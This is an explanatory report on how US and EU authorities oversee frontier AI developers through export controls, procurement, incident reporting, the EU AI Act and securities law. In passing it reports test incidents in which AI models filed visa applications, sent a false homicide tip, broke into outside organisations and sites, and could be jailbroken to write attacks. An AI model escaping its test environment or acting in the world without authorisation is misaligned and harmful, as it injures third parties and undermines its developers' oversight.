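An attorney general cannot use charity law against Anthropic, but in June 2026 the US government sent the company a letter that made it withdraw two of its models. Because the US has no comprehensive AI law, federal officials have relied on powers that exist for other reasons. They control exports, buy a lot of software, and can ask developers to show them models early.

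### How an export-control letter works

Export controls restrict what people may send abroad, mainly weapons and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department runs the dual-use system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company that needs a licence must tell the department what it wants to export, to whom and for what purpose, so officials learn about a deal before it happens. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States, including a colleague, also counts as an export.

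The Commerce Department usually publishes its controls as general rules, but it can also inform a single company by private letter that certain exports now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent these "is-informed" letters to chip companies that sell to China. The company gets no hearing first, and the public doesn't see the letter.

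An individual who wilfully breaks export-control rules can be sentenced to up to 20 years in prison. State AI safety laws fine only the company, so an export-control letter puts much more pressure on the executives who receive it.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic then needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

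The government acted on a tip from another US company, which had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the tip apparently came from Amazon, an Anthropic shareholder. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

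Two weeks later, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models. DW reported that the company would cooperate with the government on AI protocols. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

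A shutdown like this can cost far more than any fine in the state AI laws. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the following quarter. At that rate, if the two models had brought in only a tenth of sales, 19 days without them would have cost about $350 million, or 350 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The actual loss may have been smaller, because some customers could switch to an older Claude model.

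The letter gave officials no right to inspect anything inside Anthropic, but the company had a strong reason to answer their questions because it needed them to change their minds.

### Was the letter lawful?

Anthropic had to treat the letter as binding, but Commerce's legal grounds were weaker than the penalties might suggest. Mayer Brown describes two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on "emerging or foundational" technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

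Both were new uses of the law. Customers used Fable 5 over the internet and never received the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote access to software was not an export unless the provider also transferred technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought the department lacked it. The letter also covered every foreigner, while the military-intelligence rule names particular countries.

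Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). His reading of the law is open to question, because the section on emerging technologies sets up an interagency process for identifying them.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to cancel the directive, arguing partly that it exceeded the Commerce Department's authority. The 2018 act protects the department from most ordinary lawsuits over how it makes export decisions, so challengers are left with arguments that are harder to win, such as this one. A court also had less reason to rule once the department had lifted the controls. The government can therefore claim the same power again, and the next company will have to decide whether to obey before it knows whether the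 claim is valid.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The government also buys from AI developers, and its contracts can legally bind them to disclose test results or report security problems. Its leverage depends on how much a developer wants the business and how easily officials could buy elsewhere.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over such conditions. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". When the talks failed in February 2026, the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to *All Lawful Use*, a blog post from March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Altman announced within hours that they had agreed in principle for OpenAI to take Anthropic's place. Altman said he had received guarantees on the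 same two subjects, though some observers suspected they were weaker than the ones Anthropic had wanted.

A designation can do more damage than a cancelled contract because it lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems and can stop defence contractors from using that supplier's products in their military work. The designation gives officials no new information about the supplier.

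The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

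The two rulings concern different designations, so neither overrides the other. The law in the California case refers to sabotage by an "adversary", a term that hardly fits an American company that wants to negotiate its contract, while the law in the appeal refers to manipulation by "any person". Under that broader wording, the majority's reasoning could cover almost any supplier that updates its software remotely, which would give the Pentagon similar leverage over every AI company it buys from.

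On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Appeals courts grant few such requests. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The Pentagon can press an AI company hard because it has other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

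### What developers agree to show the government

Federal officials learn most about unreleased models from arrangements that developers can legally refuse.

| Arrangement | What officials learn | What they can impose under it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | How a model performs on security tests, often before release | Nothing | Voluntary agreements |
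| Early access under the June executive order | Whether a model passes a classified hacking threshold | Nothing formally, though they help choose the first outside users | Directs federal agencies; developers may decline |
| September's White House accord | Nothing directly, because audit results go to company boards | Nothing | None; Trump called it "morally binding" |
| October's incident notice | Breaches, hacks and other failures | Consequences that the notice's authors have not spelled out | No new rule |

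The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers later agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. In 2025, OpenAI said CAISI had found a way for an attacker to take control of the computer that its ChatGPT Agent was using, and that engineers had fixed the flaws within one business day.

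The centre can examine a model while the developer still has time to change it. But it cannot require developers to submit their models, and it cannot stop a release if the results are bad. A developer that expects an embarrassing result could send the model late, or leave it out of the agreement.

**The executive order.** President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. It gives the most important decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking. The director decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order does not name CAISI, but it requires officials to consult CAISI's parent agency.

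A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the officials to choose those partners. The order does not mention biological weapons or models that escape human control, so CAISI's testers could be worried about a model on those grounds even if the order doesn't cover it. The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

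Officials finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that it leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued in September that Congress needed to see the document while writing its own rules. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials treat every company the same way.

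**The accord.** On 29 September, Trump and six technology leaders, including Amodei, Brockman and Elon Musk, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
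2. A separate internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure staff fix the problems.

This would help directors learn what engineers know, a weakness in OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident. It would not help the government in the same way, because none of the four layers sends officials a report. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though an attorney general could cite a broken promise in a deception case.

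**The incident notice.** In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by four officials and chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first action was to tell AI companies, in a notice, to report incidents to the government immediately. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) traced the notice to incidents that Anthropic itself had reported. According to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026), Anthropic's models had filed 20 visa applications through a State Department website and sent Philadelphia authorities a false report of a homicide during tests. The first application dated from May and the other 19 from August. No one had processed any of them when Anthropic found out.

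These incidents hurt nobody, so California's law would probably not have required a report unless the models had also deceived Anthropic. The federal notice is much broader but has less legal backing. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports the force's leaders' warning that late notification "will not be tolerated". The leaders did not name a penalty, and they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on 15 October. A company might obey anyway, because the same administration had already shown it could take a model off the market.

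Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary and one of the force's vice chairs, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The force has 120 days from that first meeting, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

In November, the White House's AI task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report security flaws and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This could bring in more reports, since a company that expects punishment has a reason to look less closely for problems. It could also weaken deterrence if a careless company can escape the consequences by reporting quickly. The recommendation does not bind the agencies, and it would not stop a state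 from suing.

### What Congress can demand

Congress can also question insiders without passing an AI law. A committee can subpoena documents and testimony on almost any subject on which Congress could legislate, even if it doesn't suspect a violation. Lying to a committee is a crime, and a witness who ignores a subpoena can be prosecuted for contempt if the Justice Department decides to bring the case. A committee cannot fine a company or halt a model, so its leverage comes mostly from publicity and the threat of legislation. It can put the same questions to the administration, as the House committee did when it asked Kessler about the Anthropic letter. Several senators have also written to the administration for details of the secret framework. The majority party normally controls subpoenas, so the targets may change when Democrats take over the majority in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy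 coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

### Licensing without a licensing law

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these measures together amount to a licensing system. The administration sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early and tells companies when they may release it. No statute requires a company to take part, but a company that refuses knows what happened to Anthropic. Conner's Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), points out that the public does not know which models the framework covers or who may see it.

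The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is his best evidence. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners and said it did so at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The request had no legal force, yet it changed one of the most important decisions that insiders make. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had agreed to a broad launch.

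Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, had already expressed a view similar to Conner's. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, he used the phrase "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" after the White House intervened over an earlier Mythos model in the spring. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House's request, but that would have worsened its relations with the government.

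The comparison with licensing is less exact in other ways. The order expressly rejects licensing, and the framework does not cover open models. Lutnick sent his letter ten days after Trump signed the order, before any framework existed, so he cannot have been punishing Anthropic for refusing to join it. A formal system would also give companies things they now lack, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. Transformer called the current arrangement "the worst version" of a licensing regime for roughly this reason.

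The government replies that the danger was real and urgent. Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence services could use or obtain the models (Freifeld, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Mayer Brown has doubts about the legal grounds but finds that public information about the models' hacking abilities gives that concern a factual basis. There is also a case for secrecy, because a published hacking benchmark could show attackers which skills the government fears most. Even Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

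This reply is a better argument for having an emergency power than for the way officials used this one. Fear of Chinese or Russian spies does not explain why Anthropic needed a licence to serve customers in Canada, or why the government kept its reasons from the public after the models had returned.

Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also calls for a clear public process. It says the administration could start one on its own, but that the process would last only if it bound later presidents. The James Madison Institute prefers voluntary testing by CAISI, and warns that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool. Officials created a choke point without a statute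 in the June shutdown, which suggests that avoiding legislation does not prevent this problem.

### Can the government punish a company for its views?

Anthropic has publicly disagreed with the administration about military uses of AI and about regulation. The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for such speech, even by withholding something they could lawfully refuse for another reason. In the August ruling, the court found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech.

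The export-control case is less clear. Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk only months earlier. The government may instead have acted on the tip about the jailbreak. But if Anthropic was right that other companies' models had similar weaknesses, the government needed a reason to act against only Anthropic.

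Anthropic warns investors in a securities filing that government bodies could selectively target it over its policy positions. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the possible measures include investigations, licensing restrictions and visa actions against staff. Visa actions would affect researchers who have no say in what the company tells Congress.

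The same powers could also affect models' output. Conner imagines officials secretly demanding changes to a model's political content before they approve its release, or giving one party's national committee early access and denying it to the other's. He offers no evidence that either has happened. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

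A company that suspects retaliation would want to show that officials left alone a rival whose model was just as dangerous. It would need the rival's test results, which are confidential, and the government's threshold, which is classified, so it would probably have to sue before it could find out whether it had a case.

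## The European Commission's powers over AI developers

The European Commission can make a developer withdraw a model, as the US government did with Fable 5. The US relied on a private letter and a disputed reading of export law, whereas the Commission would act under a published law that EU legislators wrote for AI. By early December 2026, the Commission had only asked questions.

### Who the AI Act covers

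The EU AI Act of 2024 places duties on "providers" of general-purpose AI models, the companies that develop models able to do many kinds of task. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission's list of systemic risks includes loss of control and cyberattacks.

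Under Article 55, these providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect their models from attack. The duties began in August 2025, but Tech Policy Press notes that the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026. Providers of models put on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Only the Commission can enforce this part of the Act, as the law firm Freshfields explains, so a developer faces one regulator instead of 27. The Commission's AI Office handles enforcement. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe.

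The office has some formal sources of tip-offs, which Kwon and Casper thought regulators needed. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send it alerts. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Businesses that build products on a model can file complaints about its provider.

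### From a question to a fine

The AI Office usually starts with an informal conversation, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". If that fails, the Office can request information under Article 91, evaluate the model under Article 92, request changes to the model or its sale under Article 93, and impose a fine under Article 101.

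| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 91 | Request the documents that the Act requires, and anything else needed to judge compliance | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluation | 92 | Examine the model, including its source code | The company's information was insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk |
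| Corrective measures | 93 | Request compliance with documentation duties, or steps to reduce a systemic risk | To request risk reduction, the Commission needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Market restriction | 93 | Request that the provider limit access to the model, withdraw it or recall it | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine | 101 | Fine the provider | The provider acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond |

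The Act calls most of these steps "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. The Commission does not have to take every step, and could fine a provider for breaking Article 55 without evaluating a model.

**False or missing answers.** A provider also risks a fine if it intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, even if its outside lawyers wrote it. For example, if a company's reply omits an early warning sign because nobody asked the engineers who saw it, the Commission could fine the company without proving that anyone meant to hide the warning.

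**Access to models.** In July 2026 the Commission set out how evaluations work in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The Commission can demand the model's weights and the same access that employees have, and can make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do. Evaluators could therefore examine internal versions of a model that customers never see. Of the powers covered so far, this one gives an outsider the deepest legal access to a frontier model.

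The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. To protect their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. This requirement may also count against groups such as METR, which know the companies' systems well because they have worked with them.

**Corrective measures.** Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in Europe, but it oddly omits Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. To make a company reduce a systemic risk, the Commission apparently has to evaluate the model first, which could take months.

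A company can shorten the process by offering commitments. The Commission can make them binding and close the case, much as California and Delaware accepted OpenAI's promises. If the company breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the case.

The July regulation also lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and early evidence of a violation. A company might challenge this power in court. The AI Act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and for the procedure leading to fines, and neither obviously includes an emergency ban.

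Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. This period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step such as requesting information, but the total normally can't exceed ten years.

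### How large a fine could be

The maximum is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. At Anthropic's recent rate of $17 billion a quarter, a company would take in $68 billion a year, and its maximum fine would be

0.03 × $68 billion = $2.04 billion.

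That is about 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. A fine that large would deter the company in the earlier example, which gained $30 million by skipping a safety test, even if the chance of detection and punishment were only 1.5%. But the Commission must keep fines proportionate, so the fine for a first offence would probably be much lower than the maximum.

The cap also lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue. If revenue rose from $6 billion one year to $68 billion the next, a fine imposed in the second year could not exceed $180 million. A year later the cap would be $2.04 billion.

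Losing the European market could cost more than a fine. Suppose a quarter of the $68 billion came from the EU. If the Commission stopped the company from selling any of its models there, the company would lose about $47 million a day, and after 44 days its losses would exceed the largest possible fine. A restriction on one model would cost less, especially if customers could switch to an older one.

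### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to assess a systemic risk and how quickly to report an incident, which Article 55 does not. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act bind companies either way. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission must take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Companies that refuse to sign have to persuade officials that their own methods are good enough.

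OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission now says "most of the relevant providers" have signed.

Signatories to the safety chapter give the AI Office two main documents. A Safety and Security Framework describes the company's general approach to managing systemic risks. A Model Report describes a particular model, its risks and the company's reasons for releasing it. The AI Office normally sees the full text, whereas companies can leave trade secrets out of the similar documents that California requires.

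The Model Report also covers part of what companies do with their models in private. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, describes these provisions. The company must explain how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months. Officials could learn from this outline, months ahead, that a company intends to hand more of its research to AI.

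The code also makes companies decide which insiders are responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities to assign: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. The company must describe in its framework how it has assigned them, so an investigator would know which part of the company to ask about a failed test, and executives would find it harder to claim that the problem belonged to someone else.

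**Incident reports.** Signatories must make a first report within two days if their model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. The Commission has published a standard form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

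These rules appear to have worked better than California's after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act, according to coverage linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office still needed to ask for more information.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She didn't name the companies.

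Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Both companies had already volunteered documents about the summer's incidents (the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations), but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

Virkkunen had told the scientific panel about the first round of requests on 9 October, at a special meeting on models that escape their developers' control. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Officials wanted to know, for example, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

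On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. They could begin in December or slip to January. The newest account, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), quoted a spokesperson two days later as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. At least one may have been affected, since Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website.

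Opening a formal investigation would mainly start the procedure that can end in a fine. It would give the Commission few new ways to get information, because the Commission can already demand documents and examine models. It would also put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic at an awkward time, as OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public and Anthropic is newly listed.

### Does the research exemption cover internal tests?

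The incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts some research. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) shows that well before the incidents, lawyers had raised doubts about how far this exemption reached.

- Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service.
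- Article 3(63) leaves models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before market release out of the definition of a general-purpose model.

A broad reading of these provisions protects the companies. A hacking test is a form of research, and one of OpenAI's models was an unreleased prototype. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says the exemption also covers research aimed at making a product. On this reading, the Commission has to wait until a model reaches the market, even if that model attacks a real company first. EU legislators may have accepted that result because they did not want officials to supervise every experiment.

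A narrower reading relies on Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as its sale or use. The word "development" would add little if the Act ignored everything before release. The Code of Practice also asks signatories to manage risks along "the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

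Pistillo tries to reconcile the provisions by separating testing from internal use. He argues that the Act probably doesn't cover research and testing before a company uses a model internally. In his view, once staff use the model for ordinary business, the Act applies unless the company developed and deployed it solely for scientific research. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives his argument some support. It explains that a provider's own use of a model can sometimes count as placing it on the market, and that an exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk.

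The Commission's case therefore looks strongest for models that were already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July. If European customers could use Sol by the time of the break-in, the exemption for work before market release would no longer obviously cover it. The Act would be harder to apply to the unreleased prototype, and harder still if OpenAI never releases it. If OpenAI does release it, the Commission can ask how the company managed its risks during development.

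The Commission could also argue that OpenAI's testing was not exempt because the agents reached the real world, but this argument seems weak. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in "real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI meant its models to stay in a closed environment.

Virkkunen says existing rules can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). No court has ruled on whether they can. Either company could raise the issue when challenging a fine, but if it refused to answer questions in the meantime and turned out to be wrong, it would risk another fine.

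### Reaching evidence and people in the United States

The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out. The representative gives officials someone to contact, but may know little about how the company's engineers abroad ran a test.

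The Commission can ask for documents held in California because the duty to answer falls on the provider, wherever it keeps its files. Evaluators in Brussels could also examine a model over the internet. But if the provider handed over a misleading selection of messages, officials might never notice, because Articles 91 to 93 do not let them search its offices or question its employees under oath. A US state with a subpoena may therefore have a better chance of finding out what an executive knew.

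US export controls could also prevent the Commission from getting access to a model. If the Commission demanded access while a letter like the one about Fable 5 was in force, the company might have to choose between a European fine and prosecution in the United States. It would probably obey the US government, since its executives could go to prison.

The Commission cannot fine an executive personally under Article 101, even if the executive approved a false answer. EU courts can enforce a fine against a company's money and property in the EU, but US courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. OpenAI and Anthropic have enough European customers that they would probably pay anyway.

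A developer could avoid some of this pressure by keeping a model out of Europe. Meta did so with some of its models in 2024, blaming uncertainty about European regulation. This is expensive for a flagship product because the company loses European sales, but it costs nothing for a model that the company wants to use only inside its American offices.

Politics may limit the Commission more than the text of the Act does. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the US government opposes international AI rules, while critics in Europe complain about the pace and resources of the Commission's enforcement. Virkkunen has promised to keep enforcing the Act. If she opens the two investigations, the AI Office's small safety staff will have to examine some of the world's most valuable companies.

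## What securities filings reveal

The European Commission has to ask a developer for information, but a company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish its accounts and a long description of its business, even if nobody suspects it of anything. Until Anthropic did so in October 2026, outsiders knew about its finances mainly from leaks and what its executives chose to announce.

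### How a large company avoids public accounts

US law requires a company to register securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling them, unless an exemption applies. Large private companies usually rely on Regulation D, which exempts sales to "accredited" investors such as banks, funds and wealthy individuals. The theory is that these investors can demand the information they need and can afford to lose their money. The main exemption under Regulation D does not limit how much a company can raise.

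In return, the company files a short notice called Form D within 15 days of the first sale. It names the directors and executive officers and gives the size of the offering. It contains no financial statements and nothing about products or risks, and the company can tick "Decline to Disclose" instead of giving its revenue. A notice like this could cover the whole of OpenAI's current fundraising, in which the company is seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes.

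A private company must register with the SEC once it has more than $10 million in assets and 2,000 people, or 500 who are not accredited investors, hold one class of its shares. Employees who received their shares as pay do not count. A fund normally counts as one holder, however many people put money into it. If 50 funds with 400 investors each buy shares, they count as 50 holders, even though 20,000 people have a stake in the company. A company that controls who may buy its shares can therefore stay under the threshold almost indefinitely.

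### The ban on fraud still applies

No exemption lets a private company lie to its investors. The SEC can sue over a false statement about something important to investors, or a half-truth that misleads them, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges if the deception was deliberate.

In April 2025 the SEC and the Justice Department both brought cases against Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. He had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the charges, the automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines were doing the work by hand.

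The rule would also cover a frontier developer that raised money with false claims about its safety tests. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the SEC was investigating whether OpenAI had misled investors, though no public charges appear to have followed. But the Supreme Court held in 2024 that complete silence does not violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, even when investors would have wanted the information. A private company therefore usually faces less legal risk if it tells investors nothing about an incident than if it tells them only part of what happened.

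### From a confidential draft to a listing

A company that wants to list its shares prepares a registration statement, which for most American companies is Form S-1. It can first send a draft to the SEC confidentially. Anthropic announced that it had done this on 1 June 2026. For almost five months SEC staff could read drafts that the public could not, although one leaked in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*).

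AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its S-1 and every earlier confidential draft at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where it pitches its shares to investors. Outsiders can then compare the drafts and see which warnings the company added or softened. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, so its road show could begin on 10 November at the earliest.

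SEC staff send the company written comments, typically asking it to explain a number or support a claim, and the company answers by amending the document. The SEC releases these letters no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, so its questions to Anthropic will probably become public from mid-December. Staff review only the document and do not visit laboratories or test models. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns buyers that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of its contents.

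### Who answers for a false statement

Buyers can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or left out something the rules required. They do not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake.

The directors are also liable, as are the officers who sign. The chief executive and the heads of finance and accounting must sign. Each person can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what they signed. A director who has read only a summary of the safety tests therefore has a personal reason to ask for more. Anyone who wilfully makes a false statement in the document can go to prison for up to five years.

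The sums can be enormous. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News, at a price that Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, put at $83 a share. That makes about 980 million shares. If the price fell to $50 because a false statement came to light, the buyers could claim up to

980 million × ($83 − $50) ≈ $32 billion.

This is 32,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The securities law counts losses only from the offering price, so someone who paid $111.50 when trading opened could claim no more per share than someone who paid the offering price of $83. Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering, which becomes hard once insiders start selling their own shares on the same market.

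Insiders rarely pay much of a settlement themselves, because the company and its insurers normally cover it. Exceptions include the former directors of the telecoms company WorldCom, who paid about $25 million of their own money after its collapse.

### What Anthropic's filings added

The table combines Nolan's (2026) description of the October S-1, in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, with Rijo's (2026) comparison of that filing and its November amendment, in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

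| Subject | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, against $1.2 billion a year earlier; $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone |
| Operating result | A loss of $693 million in the first half; a loss of $567 million in the third quarter |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion in the first half, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes |
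| Spending commitments | About $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure |
| Customers | The top five supplied about 25% of revenue; nearly half of all revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces |
| Misuse | An estimated 5–7% of this year's revenue came from customers who turned out to be breaking Anthropic's usage policies |
| Control | The founders' 50.1% vote; non-voting shares, held mostly by business partners |
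| Risks | About 94 pages of them, including models that got into outside systems without permission during security tests |

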